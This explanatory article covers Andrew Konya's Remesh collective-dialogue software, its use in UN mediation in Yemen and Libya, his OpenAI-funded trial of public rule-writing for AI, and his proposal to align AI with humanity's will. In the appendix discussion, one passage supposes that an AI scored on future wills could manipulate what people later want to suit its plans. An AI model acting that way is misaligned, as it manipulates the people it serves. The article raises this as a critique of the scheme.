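# Andrew Konya on collective dialogues as a route to democratic AI alignment

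## How Konya came to build Remesh, and how its dialogues work (2012 to 2022)

Andrew Konya is a physicist by training and a co-founder of Remesh, a company whose software lets one moderator hold a written conversation with hundreds or thousands of people at once. He proposes that AI developers use such conversations, known as collective dialogues, to learn what the public wants from AI and then build systems that serve it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. People intend different things, so whoever aligns a system also decides, knowingly or not, whose values it follows.

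OpenAI funded an early test of the proposal in 2023, when it chose Konya's team and nine others from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to the notice for OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* event. Konya had first built the method about a decade earlier with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in mind, and United Nations mediators began using it before any AI company did.

### From a hackathon to a market research company

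Konya earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Kent State University in Ohio in 2010 and stayed on for graduate work in computational physics. Remesh (2021) traces its origins to November 2012, during a week of fighting between Israel and Hamas, when Konya was talking regularly over Skype with friends on both sides. They came to think that neither government's actions represented its people, and one friend jokingly challenged him to write software that did. In Kent State's *Alumnus Who Aimed to Solve Major Problem Raises $25 Million*, Konya said the conflict was hard to solve partly because ordinary citizens had no clear voice at the negotiating table.

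Konya built a prototype at a student hackathon in 2013. According to Kent State University's *Andrew Konya, BS ’10, PhD candidate* (2016), the software let a group speak as a single voice in real time, basing each message on a flash poll that took about a minute. He and Aaron Slodov, a former Google engineer, founded Remesh in 2014. The two had met as Kent State undergraduates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU student startup software company secures $1 million in angel investment* (2016).

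Peace talks could not fund Remesh's software development, so the company turned from a social app into a market research tool while at the Techstars start-up programme in New York (in 2015 according to the company, 2016 according to Kent State University). Gary Ellis, a former political operative, joined there as third co-founder. Investors put in $10 million and later $25 million. When Remesh announced that Ellis would replace Konya as chief executive, it said it had more than 1,000 client companies, including Barclays and Nestlé. Konya took the new post of chief science officer. The profile site me.sh dates that change to April 2023, shortly before his work on AI policy began to appear.

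Slodov said in 2016 that the software could pick out the top answer, which "in theory, best represents that entire group". The current version instead gives the moderator an estimated level of agreement with every answer in every segment of the audience. This output is more modest but more useful, because a single top answer doesn't show who disagrees with it.

### What happens in a dialogue

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. A participant clicks a link and fills in demographic details. The moderator then sends a message to read, an ordinary poll question, or an open prompt. The open prompt starts what they call a collective response process, which distinguishes the method.

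Each participant first writes an answer in their own words. The software then shows them other people's answers, and they vote in two ways. In an agreement vote, they say whether they agree with a single answer, and in a pair-choice vote, they say which of two answers they prefer. Voting makes people read one another's answers, and the software uses the votes to estimate how many people in each demographic group agree with each answer.

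A dialogue usually has around ten open prompts and takes a participant between 15 minutes and an hour. In a live dialogue, everyone takes part at the same time and each round lasts a few minutes. When a round closes, participants see what share of the group agreed with their own answer, along with a representative selection of other answers. The moderator sees the results too, and can leave the script to follow up on something unexpected. In an asynchronous dialogue, people join when they can over several days. This suits people with jobs or poor connections, but gives the moderator much less chance to react. Organisers often combine the two by leaving a live dialogue open afterwards.

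A survey reaches as many people as a collective dialogue, but it mostly confines them to answers that the researcher thought of. A focus group lets people use their own words, and a moderator can probe their answers, but it has room for perhaps ten people, and a confident speaker can dominate. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), including Konya, place collective dialogue systems between the two. They concede that these systems lack some of the humanising effect and depth of reasoning of a face-to-face meeting. They add that the software is rarely the main cost. Recruiting participants, briefing them and interpreting what they wrote takes skilled staff, and a thorough analysis of one dialogue can take dozens of hours.

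The platform most similar to Remesh is Polis, an open-source tool best known for its use in Taiwan. Polis participants also write statements (of up to 140 characters in the interface that Goldberg and colleagues show) and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. But a Polis conversation has one standing topic and no moderator asking a sequence of questions. Polis also groups people by how they vote, whereas Remesh normally reports results by demographic categories that the organiser chose in advance, such as age, region or religion. Polis can therefore reveal a division nobody thought to ask about, but it can miss that women or a particular minority reject a popular idea if their other votes look like everyone else's. Remesh can show that rejection, but only if the organiser included the category.

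### Filling in the missing votes

No participant can vote on every response. In a hypothetical dialogue, 1,000 people each write one response and cast 20 agreement votes. A table with a row for each person and a column for each response would have a million cells, and the votes would fill 20,000 of them, or 2%. Each response would get about 20 votes, too few for a raw count to reliably estimate the opinion of all 1,000 people. When opinion divides evenly, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

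Remesh deals with this by predicting the other 98%. Konya later gave the general task the name elicitation inference. An early version appears in Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, which Konya co-wrote with a colleague at the UN and two at Remesh. Bilich and colleagues had first presented the work at a workshop in 2019. Their model assigns a number $m_{ij}$ to how much person $i$ likes response $j$, and turns it into a probability of agreement:

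$$p(i \text{ agrees with } j) = \sigma(m_{ij} + b_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $b_i$ represents how readily person $i$ agrees in general. For a pair-choice vote, the probability that $i$ prefers response $j$ to response $k$ is $\sigma(m_{ij} - m_{ik})$. The term $b_i$ cancels, so the choices of a person who agrees with everything still reveal something about their views. In the team's tests, an equal mix of the two kinds of vote came close to the best accuracy.

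These equations alone would not fill an empty cell, since each $m_{ij}$ could take any value. The model therefore caps the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The cap favours tables that a few underlying patterns can explain. If people who like response A nearly always like response B, the model can use a vote on A to fill in a missing vote on B.

For the test, 110 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site held a live conversation on questions such as what they liked to do in their free time. A typical question drew 136 responses and about 3,000 votes in four minutes. The team hid some of the agreement votes and used the model to predict them. Accuracy rose with the number of votes per person and levelled off at around 15 votes, where the model predicted 70% to 80% of the hidden votes correctly. At that point, the model's estimate of the whole group's agreement with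 a response had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, by the model's own calculation. Live use depends on speed, and a fast approximation produced those estimates in about ten seconds, compared with 20 minutes or more for the standard method.

The 70% to 80% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the votes were "agree". A program that always predicted "agree" would score exactly that share, which may be high in a friendly conversation about hobbies. The ±1.5 points is the model's own estimate of its error, and nobody had the full table to check it against. The test was also easy because agreement votes covered about a tenth of the cells, five times the density in the invented example above.

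The workshop paper *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of scale with STUMP, which joins a latent factor model to a large language model. Much like the 2019 model, the latent factor part places people and responses along a few hidden dimensions and predicts agreement from how well they match. The language model adds the meaning of the text, so STUMP can predict agreement with a response that nobody has voted on yet by using votes on similar responses, including those in another conversation or another language.

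Their main result concerns the number of votes needed, and includes no new accuracy figure to compare with the one from 2019. For $N$ people, $K$ responses and $n$ votes, they define data efficiency as $NK/n$, the number of table cells obtained per vote cast. In the invented example, it is 1,000,000 divided by 20,000, or 50. They report sampling schemes in which efficiency grows in proportion to $n$, so the votes needed per person stay constant as the dialogue grows. If both people and responses double in the example, the table has four million cells, 20 votes per person fill only 1% of it, and efficiency is 100. If the result holds in practice, there is no obvious limit to the size of a dialogue. The title also shows the direction Konya's work was taking by 2022. "Multi-principal-agent alignment" means getting one agent, which may be an AI system, to act for many people whose views it cannot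 ask for in full.

Errors in the predicted votes distort the results most for small groups. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people belong to a minority. Together they cast 1,000 votes, or one per response, so the minority's reported agreement with any given response is almost entirely a prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that ten of the 50 disagree, the total for all participants moves by one percentage point and the minority's figure moves by 20. These errors may not be random, because the model learns its patterns mostly from the majority and has few votes to learn from when a minority departs from its usual allies on a single issue. Konya and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in 2025. They ranked statements by agreement in the group that agreed least, so a wrong prediction for one subgroup could exclude a statement that in fact had support in every group.

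### Yemen, Libya and the UN's digital dialogues

The 2019 paper argued that peace mediators face a trade-off. Including the public makes a settlement more likely to last, but consultation is slow, and opinion shifts while it runs. If a round took about two minutes, a mediator could run many in an hour. Bilich and colleagues calculated that shortening an average conflict by a week would save 230 lives and $380 million. They simply divided global totals by the number of conflicts, and assumed a benefit that a trial would have to demonstrate. They were more careful about risk, and listed unrepresentative participants, a faulty model and misread results as problems to guard against before anyone used the tool in an active war.

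In February 2020 The Next Web (2020) reported that the UN planned to hold online dialogues, with a text-message system in development for people without internet access. Four months later, on 8 and 9 June, the office of the UN envoy for Yemen (OSESGY) ran three hours of live discussion with more than 500 Yemenis on a ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian aid. OSESGY's own account, *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, calls this the first use of the technology by an active UN mediation. The envoy, Martin Griffiths, acknowledged that digital consultation had limits in "reach and representation".

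The same account includes interviews with two participants, which are more informative than the official remarks. Both valued anonymity, and Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, thought it let people talk freely. But Baider had to keep refreshing the page because of slow internet, and Muna Luqman, who founded a humanitarian organisation, could not answer most of the open questions before the next one arrived. "I'm very fast in replying," she said. The open answers are the reason to prefer this method to a poll, but the minute-by-minute pace that the 2019 paper presented as its achievement kept Luqman from giving most of hers.

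Stephanie Williams, acting head of the UN mission in Libya, held a dialogue with 1,000 people there in January 2021. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% wanted national elections on 24 December 2021 and 69% wanted a unified interim government before then. Every participant supported the October 2020 ceasefire. Such unanimity in a country just out of civil war suggests that opponents either stayed away or kept quiet. Williams promised to use the results in all the talks the UN was running.

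By 2025 the UN had run more than 60 collective dialogues on Remesh, by Konya and colleagues' count, in countries including Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. In 2024 Konya returned to the conflict that had led him to build Remesh, with dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

The strongest claims that the dialogues changed a negotiation concern Libya. EnterpriseAM, a regional news service, reported that mediators brought the responses to the ceasefire negotiations as the opinion of the public. According to an article that TRANSCEND republished, the results reached a broadcast audience of 1.7 million and gave the peace process "significant legitimacy", but the article relies on a paper that Konya co-wrote. The January 2021 session took place three months after the ceasefire was signed, so it cannot have helped bring it about, though other sessions may have been held earlier.

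Williams claims less. She told Costa (2025), in *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, that the mission held five sessions over five months, mainly with young people. She said the sessions showed that most Libyans wanted elections and helped the mission rebut claims on social media that elections were impossible. This effect on public argument is plausible, and Williams was best placed to see it, though she also had some interest in reporting it. She does not identify any clause in an agreement or concession by one of the parties that came from a dialogue, and Libya did not hold the December 2021 elections.

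Ali Altiok, a doctoral student at the University of Notre Dame, interviewed people who had taken part in the Libyan and Yemeni sessions. In his 2023 talk, *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, he called the evidence that such tools help peacemaking "thin". His preliminary findings were that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, raised new privacy concerns and broke the peacebuilders' rule of doing no harm. In *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (2025), Wählisch and Kufus, former UN practitioners who are friendlier to the technology, also call much of the existing research descriptive and tied to single cases. Neither the enthusiasts nor the critics have compared talks that used a dialogue with similar talks that did not, and it is hard to see how they could with so few peace processes to study.

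It is easier to measure who takes part. When the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) consulted the public again in 2026, it combined a live digital dialogue with telephone and online surveys. According to UNSMIL's *Have Your Say Public Survey Results* (2026), 15% of the 5,964 people who answered the online survey were women, and 78% had a university degree.

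## Writing rules for AI assistants with the US public (2023)

Konya first tried collective dialogues on AI policy in the United States, where a recruitment company could supply a roughly representative sample within days. OpenAI paid for the work. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic way of setting rules for AI systems and try it on at least 500 people. Applicants could choose from a list of questions, such as when an AI assistant should give medical advice. OpenAI cared more about the process than the answers, and described the experiments as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

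Konya worked with Lisa Schirch, a professor of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, Colin Irwin of the University of Liverpool and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the process they built and tested in three months. Members of the public contradict one another, so no policy can reflect all their views. The team therefore copied peace negotiators, who look first for points every side can accept. The public also lacks some of the knowledge a good policy needs, so the team taught participants about an issue before asking for their views, as a citizens' assembly does, and had experts revise the draft. A citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a few people can run a collective dialogue in days for thousands.

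### The five steps

The process begins with a dialogue among 200 to 300 people. They read about AI assistants and the issue, compare experiences and weigh trade-offs before saying what they think an assistant should do. Remesh then uses elicitation inference to estimate how much each demographic group agrees with each answer.

In the second step, software turns those answers into a draft policy. It starts with bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that have support across groups that usually disagree. The team's measure was max-min agreement. If $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the shares of each of $N$ groups that agree with an answer, its score is

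$$b = \min(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_N)$$

The team divided people by characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and political party, and scored each answer by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. For example, if three groups agree with an answer at rates of 90%, 85% and 55%, it scores 55. An answer with rates of 72%, 70% and 68% scores 68 and wins, although its average is 70% and the other answer's is about 77%.

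GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, summarises the top answers to each question and writes policy clauses from them, following two example clauses that the team supplied. The software then looks for the answer that best supports each clause. GPT-4 rates how strongly the clause follows from that answer, from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies this entailment score by the answer's max-min agreement. In Konya and colleagues' example, a clause told the assistant to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. Its entailment score was 0.8 and the supporting answer's max-min agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

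This clause goes further than the answer it is based on. The participant wanted the assistant to stress the importance of seeing a professional when users clearly intend to base a health decision on vaccine information. GPT-4 dropped the condition and the advice, and added the links and the peer-reviewed studies. An entailment score of 0.8 seems high given these changes. The facilitators see each clause next to its supporting answer, so they can catch such changes if they look for them. From the 30 to 40 clauses GPT-4 typically writes, they make the final selection by hand, choosing 7 to 15 that are well supported, fit together and don't repeat one another.

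Experts revise the draft in the third step. An early version of the medical policy required the assistant to rely on "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence, so the team added a clause that ranks medical society guidelines first, followed by meta-analyses, single randomised trials, observational studies and doctors' opinions.

The draft then goes back to the public for a second dialogue, in which participants say what worries them about each part, suggest improvements and give reasons for and against supporting the policy. The facilitators try to address the objections. They also collect the most widely shared reasons on both sides into a short citizens' statement.

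For the final vote, about 1,000 people read the finished policy and the citizens' statement, then say whether they support each clause and the policy as a whole. The team reports overall support and bridging support, which is the lowest support among the demographic groups. At this stage GPT-4 also compares every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts in any of the three trials, but it rated 73% to 87% of the comparisons as neutral. Finding no conflicts was close to guaranteed, because a rule about medical sources has little to do with most human rights.

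### Three policies and their support

The team ran the process three times, for medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and involved more than 1,500 people, who wrote around 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour. Each run cost about $10,000, which covered recruitment but apparently not the time researchers spent writing the discussion guides, choosing the clauses and making the revisions.

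The guidelines on wars and conflicts had 81% support, those on vaccines 78% and those on medical advice 75%. Bridging support was between 70% and 75%, and support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. A clause from the vaccine policy reads: "In cases of contradiction between pharmaceutical company information and medical journals, prioritize medical journals."

The team chose vaccines as a hard case. At a demonstration day in September 2023, recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team's presenter said it was unclear whether the early result reflected the process or an issue "that just wasn't that contentious" across party lines. The vaccine guidelines later won at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, and did better overall than the medical ones. This may be partly because the guidelines cover how an assistant should handle information,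 so participants didn't have to settle whether anyone should get vaccinated. People who distrust vaccines and people who trust them can both want an assistant to believe a medical journal over a drug company.

Chance can also shift the bridging figures for or against the policies. Each demographic group in the final vote had at least 100 members. In a group of 100 with true support of 78%, the measured figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. Across 20 separate groups of that size with the same true support, the lowest measured figure would average about 70%. Many of the real groups were larger, and groups overlapped, so the effect was probably smaller, but some of the gap between overall and bridging support may be noise. In the first dialogue, with 200 to 300 people and mostly predicted votes, the same noise makes it harder to tell which answers really bridge the groups.

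The sample leaned towards people who like AI, with more participants excited about its future and fewer concerned than in a Pew Research Center survey. Excited participants were more likely to support the policies. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10% lower in the most skewed case, the final vote on medical advice. That would be roughly two-thirds of the public instead of three-quarters. The sample also had too few Hispanic people, Protestants and college graduates. Konya and colleagues suggest using phone calls, messaging apps and in-person help to reach people who are rarely online, which would raise the cost.

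### What a vote without an alternative can show

Participants in the final vote could support the policy or not. They didn't compare it with OpenAI's existing rules, a policy written by the experts alone, or one that GPT-4 had drafted without public input. Most people will approve of a list of sensible instructions, so support of 75% to 81% could be a strong result or an ordinary one. Showing a different policy to each random half of the sample would have helped to tell which, and need not have cost much more, since the 1,000 voters were already recruited.

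Konya and colleagues don't discuss such a comparison. They admit that they had no objective measure of a policy's quality, and suggest checking policies for contradictions or testing whether different people interpret a clause the same way. They also say that the clauses may need tighter definitions and better handling of unusual cases before a developer could use them directly. OpenAI had limited its grants to questions about model behaviour partly because a company can test a rule by changing a model and comparing the results. The team measured only support for the text and didn't test an assistant that followed the guidelines.

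The evidence that participants changed their minds is also weak. Before and after the first two dialogues, the team asked participants whether the public had useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. Support for each policy also rose after people voted on its clauses one by one. No control group answered the questions twice without the discussion in between, so repetition or a wish to please the researchers could explain some of the increase. The team calls the results only "basic evidence" of deliberation. In the plan for the final dialogue, participants vote on the whole policy after voting on its clauses, so the headline support figures are probably the higher, later ones.

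The facilitators had a great deal of influence. They wrote the educational material and the questions, chose the clauses, found experts through their personal networks, decided which objections to act on and picked the arguments that voters would read. Another team could have produced a different policy with the same public. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the process's legitimacy. They propose a detailed guide that leaves facilitators fewer decisions, along with more automation, oversight of the facilitators and publication of what they did. Giving two teams the same issue would also have shown how far their policies differed.

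Their process also has no way to settle an issue on which people don't agree. If a developer has to decide whether an assistant will answer a certain kind of question, leaving the matter out of the guidelines just hands the decision back to the developer. The authors reply that organisers could replace max-min agreement with a simple count of approvals, or use bridging during the discussion and approvals for the final choice of clauses. They also offer a more general score:

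$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i - a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i - a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}}$$

Here, $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees with answer $i$, $b_i$ is that answer's max-min agreement, and $s_j$ is the group's share of the population. The score is a weighted average of agreement. Raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to the groups that agree least, and $\beta$ controls how much a group's size counts. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the score is overall agreement, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit and $\beta$ falls to 0, it becomes max-min agreement.

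In the invented example above, with three groups of equal size, the answer with 90%, 85% and 55% agreement leads 72 to 70 when $\alpha$ is 2 but loses 69 to 70 when $\alpha$ is 3. Someone has to choose $\alpha$, and the authors think the right choice may vary with the situation.

No value of $\alpha$ helps people whose group isn't on the list. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) includes a finding from Konya's team that every session contained a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on what assistants may answer. If such people make up 15% of every age group, religion and party, a restriction that all of them reject can still have a max-min agreement of 85%, because they are a minority of opinion rather than a demographic minority. Konya and colleagues note that organisers could instead form the groups from voting patterns, as Polis does, but used demographic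 groups in all three runs.

### How bridging compares with other ways of selecting opinions

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared bridging with several other methods on data from Remesh dialogues about the right to protest. Each method had to choose a few answers to represent all participants. A participant counted as unrepresented if they approved of none of the chosen answers.

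Some of the competing methods aimed for proportional representation. Their basic requirement, justified representation, comes from the theory of elections. If 300 people choose five answers, each answer corresponds to 60 people. Whenever 60 or more participants approve of the same answer, at least one of them must approve of an answer on the final list. This guarantees little to the other 59, and a couple of very popular answers can sometimes satisfy the requirement. A stricter version therefore assigns each participant to one of the chosen answers, in groups of about equal size. Hafid and colleagues added their own version, which also avoids near-duplicates.

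Two of the six questions in the data were controversial enough to make the choice difficult. On these, taking the answers with the most approvals left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Bridging did consistently better, but it usually left more people out than the proportional methods, particularly when the list was short. It was best at finding an answer acceptable to every political group, which is what its formula rewards. Hafid and colleagues call it "a strong compromise", with the drawback that organisers must ask participants for sensitive information, such as their political leanings, and rely on their replies.

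The ranking of methods is based on only two questions, and most of the votes were Remesh's predictions. But the researchers found the same pattern in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, where every vote was real. They haven't yet tried the methods in a live dialogue, where the selected answers could change what participants write next.

A proportional list can contain two answers that contradict each other, which is useful in a summary of public opinion but not in a set of rules. Konya's team could have used a proportional method to choose the arguments in the citizens' statement, which might then have included the views of people who opposed all restrictions. But to choose the clauses, the team would still have needed a way to decide between people who want a restriction and people who don't.

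### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI reported on the grants in January 2024 and announced a Collective Alignment team, which would build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape OpenAI's models. The team would also run pilots based on the grant projects. In April 2024, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said that OpenAI was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into how it develops and releases models.

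Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences" (quoted in Perrigo, 2024, *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*). Konya's process instead has participants learn about the issue and read what others think before they vote, on the assumption that people's initial preferences are a poor basis for policy.

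OpenAI's later work was closer to Altman's idea. In 2024 the company first released the Model Spec, a public document containing its rules for model behaviour. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), a post on a major revision, that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some of the changes. That August it published a fuller exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good response. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

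Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The participants had judged the responses without discussing them, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. Konya's team had included both a discussion and that check in its 2023 process. OpenAI listed the missing check among the limitations of its study, and wrote that better methods would need to give people more context and more time to deliberate.

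OpenAI does not appear to have adopted any of the three sets of guidelines. Its account of the August 2025 exercise mentions neither the guidelines nor Remesh. The grant project may have influenced the Collective Alignment team's thinking without leaving a public trace, since OpenAI staff had followed the work closely and Lee described it in some detail. On average, 85% of participants supported a clause in the guidelines saying that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arose and AI's capabilities changed.

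It was uncertain from the start whether OpenAI would ever bind itself to public input, as Perrigo reported in *TIME*, and competition in the industry made it less likely. A critic argued in Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* that the grant programme treated democracy as a way to provide "a thin patina of legitimacy" and left the authoritative decisions elsewhere. OpenAI's own account of its procedure, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), supports the point about authority: anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from across its departments approve the final text. The public can comment, and OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, but no outside group has a vote. In October 2026, the company published its latest revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganising the document around five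 values, including faithfulness to human intent.

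## The argument for aligning AI with the will of humanity (2023)

In the policy experiment, Konya's team asked the public for rules on three narrow topics. In December 2023, he and seven co-authors made a far broader case in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023). They argue that governments, companies and advanced AI systems should all steer towards the future that humanity wants, and that collective dialogues can help find out what that is. The co-authors included Aviv Ovadya and Lisa Schirch, who had worked on the policy experiment, and Flynn Devine of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They call their approach deliberative alignment. OpenAI used the same name in December 2024 for an unrelated training method that teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers.

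### The argument and its first premise

The argument starts from the value judgement that humanity should keep and expand its power to choose its own future. Every powerful system aims at some range of futures, which Konya and colleagues call its alignment target. Whoever sets one target for all such systems, or for a single system stronger than the rest, largely decides what happens to everyone. So if humanity is to decide, the target has to be humanity's own will, and any other target risks overriding that will. Systems that affect only some people, such as a local government, should follow the will of those people.

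The authors tell readers who would rather hand the future to superior machines that the paper "is probably not for you". Few readers will object on that ground, but more will doubt that human wishes should count without limit. The authors define the will of humanity as the will of people alive today, so animals and future generations matter only as far as living people care about them. They also list as an open problem the possibility that AI systems might one day be conscious and have a will of their own.

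The last step is also incomplete, because people can get what they want without choosing it. A guardian who always buys what a child would have picked still makes every decision. Whether an AI that served humanity's will would preserve humanity's power to choose depends on how it learned that will and whether people could still stop it.

### What counts as will

The definition comes from Thomas Hobbes, who described will as "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". A person weighs the options, and the will is whatever inclination remains when they act. Konya and colleagues broaden this considerably. Because technology lets a small action have huge effects, as when someone presses a button to launch a rocket, they extend a person's will to their considered judgements about all possible futures. But Hobbes was describing someone about to act. Most people have never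 considered most possible futures, and a judgement they form only when a researcher asks for it may depend on how the researcher asks.

Will is narrower than preference because it covers only preferences about the future that result from deliberation and are strong enough to make someone act. What a person lingers on while scrolling social media doesn't qualify. Software that makes it easier to act turns more preferences into will, and the authors concede that if acting took no effort, every considered preference about the future would count as will. They keep the term "will" partly because it is tied to agency and partly because they find it more inspiring.

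So a survey can't measure will just by asking people what they want. People have to act voluntarily, knowing how their action will affect the future. An election meets this test, and a dialogue can too if participants know who will use their votes and for what. The authors say that the UN's dialogues in Libya met it, because the organisers explained how they would use the results and paid nobody to take part. They add that the two sides agreed the ceasefire a week after Stephanie Williams held her first dialogue. The dialogue could have had some influence, but the sides may already have been close to a deal.

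By the same standard, the votes in the team's own policy experiment hardly count as will, because the participants earned an hourly wage and OpenAI had said in advance that the results would not bind it.

### The will matrix and how little of it people could fill in

To make will something a computer can use, Konya and colleagues propose a table called the will matrix. As in Remesh's table of votes, each row is a person, but a column can be any item that describes some feature of a possible future, such as a wish, a moral principle or even a video. The entry $w_{ij}$ records how well item $j$ matches the will of person $i$. If $m_{jk}$ is how well item $j$ fits a possible future $k$, then that future suits person $i$ to the degree

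$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, m_{jk}$$

Suppose someone gives 0.8 to "Buses are free" and 0.5 to "Taxes do not rise". A future with free buses and higher taxes fits the first item at 1 and the second at −1, so it scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If other people then add "Nobody pays bus fares" and "Bus travel costs nothing", and the same person gives each of them 0.8, the score rises to 1.9, although neither the person nor the future has changed. Anyone who wanted free buses could exploit this by submitting the same wish in many wordings. The authors leave open how to combine items, and note that existing social choice research doesn't directly cover the problem.

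The table's size is a harder problem. If each of 8 billion people adds one item, the table has 8 billion columns. A person voting every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 2,500 years to fill their row. If each person cast a more realistic 20 votes, the table would have one real vote for every 400 million cells.

AI would have to supply nearly everything else. It would predict how people would vote on existing items. Because there is no end to the futures one could describe, it would also write new items and predict the votes on those. The authors rely on Konya's 2022 result that the number of votes needed per person may stay constant as a dialogue grows, but Remesh dialogues have had hundreds or thousands of participants, not billions. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), a critical review of such tools, gives the reported accuracy of Remesh's predictions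 as 75% to 80%. At least one predicted vote in five would then be wrong, and as in an ordinary dialogue, the errors would distort the results most for minorities.

### Extrapolating what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for the goal of a superintelligent AI, had suggested a much bolder kind of extrapolation. In its example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". He wanted an AI to act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those improved wishes agreed.

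Konya and colleagues call volition, as researchers on friendly AI use the word, "basically synonymous" with will, but the example of Fred shows a difference. His last inclination before acting is to take box A, so that is his will in Hobbes's sense. Because he is mistaken, it isn't his volition. The will matrix starts from votes people actually cast. Konya and colleagues want those votes published, so outsiders could inspect them, which they couldn't do with the wishes of an imaginary, wiser humanity. But if AI fills in nearly all of the matrix, both proposals would require people to trust a machine's account of judgements they never made.

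Yudkowsky's plan includes safeguards that the will matrix lacks. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where humanity's future choices were unpredictable, it would leave the options open, and if the extrapolation became too chaotic, it would stop or call a programmer. Under Konya and colleagues' basic rule, the system takes the action with the highest score, even if every available action scores badly.

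### From a table of wishes to an action

They use the term alignment system for anything that tries to bring the future closer to what people want. Such a system has to learn their will, identify possible actions, predict the effects, judge how well the effects match the will, and carry out the best action. A democratic government does this with elections, draft laws, impact studies, votes in parliament and an executive. In mathematical form, the best action is

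$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{\tau>t} \sum_k P(x_\tau^k \mid x_t, a)\; \phi(x_\tau^k, w_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the world now, and $P$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $x^k$ at a later time $\tau$. The function $\phi$ measures how well that state matches $w_t$, the will recorded today.

This version gives outcomes in the year 3000 the same weight as next year's and ignores any change in what people want. In an appendix, Konya and colleagues add a discount $\beta$ for distant outcomes, along with weights for past wills and predicted future ones. They write that setting all three to zero restores the simple version, but $\beta$ would have to be 1, since at zero only the present moment counts. If future wills count, an AI could raise its score by changing what people later want to suit its plans. The appendix doesn't address this risk.

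For a chatbot, the actions are possible answers to a prompt. For each answer, the system calls a language model once to predict the answer's effect on the future, then makes further calls to rate, from −1 to 1, how well that effect fits each item in the matrix. It multiplies each rating by humanity's overall support for the item, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. A developer could also use the totals as a reward in training.

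In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method, people rate an AI's answers. Asking about outcomes instead helps because people may like an answer whose effects they would dislike, and because their views on outcomes still apply when an AI does something nobody has rated. But the method depends on how well the AI predicts effects. It also needs one call per item, so scoring a single answer against a matrix with billions of items would take billions of calls. Konya and his co-authors suggest training a model to learn the scores, which would avoid most of those calls.

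They tried the calculation on a very small scale. GPT-3.5 scored its own replies to a few prompts, including a question about the morality of abortion and a request for instructions on taking LSD, against a few sample items. GPT-4 then worked through one example with three items. The trials showed that existing models could carry out the steps and return numbers. No participants had voted on the items, and the paper reports no comparison of the scores with human judgements, so the trials give little evidence of whether the numbers were right.

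### Could AI and deliberation improve each other?

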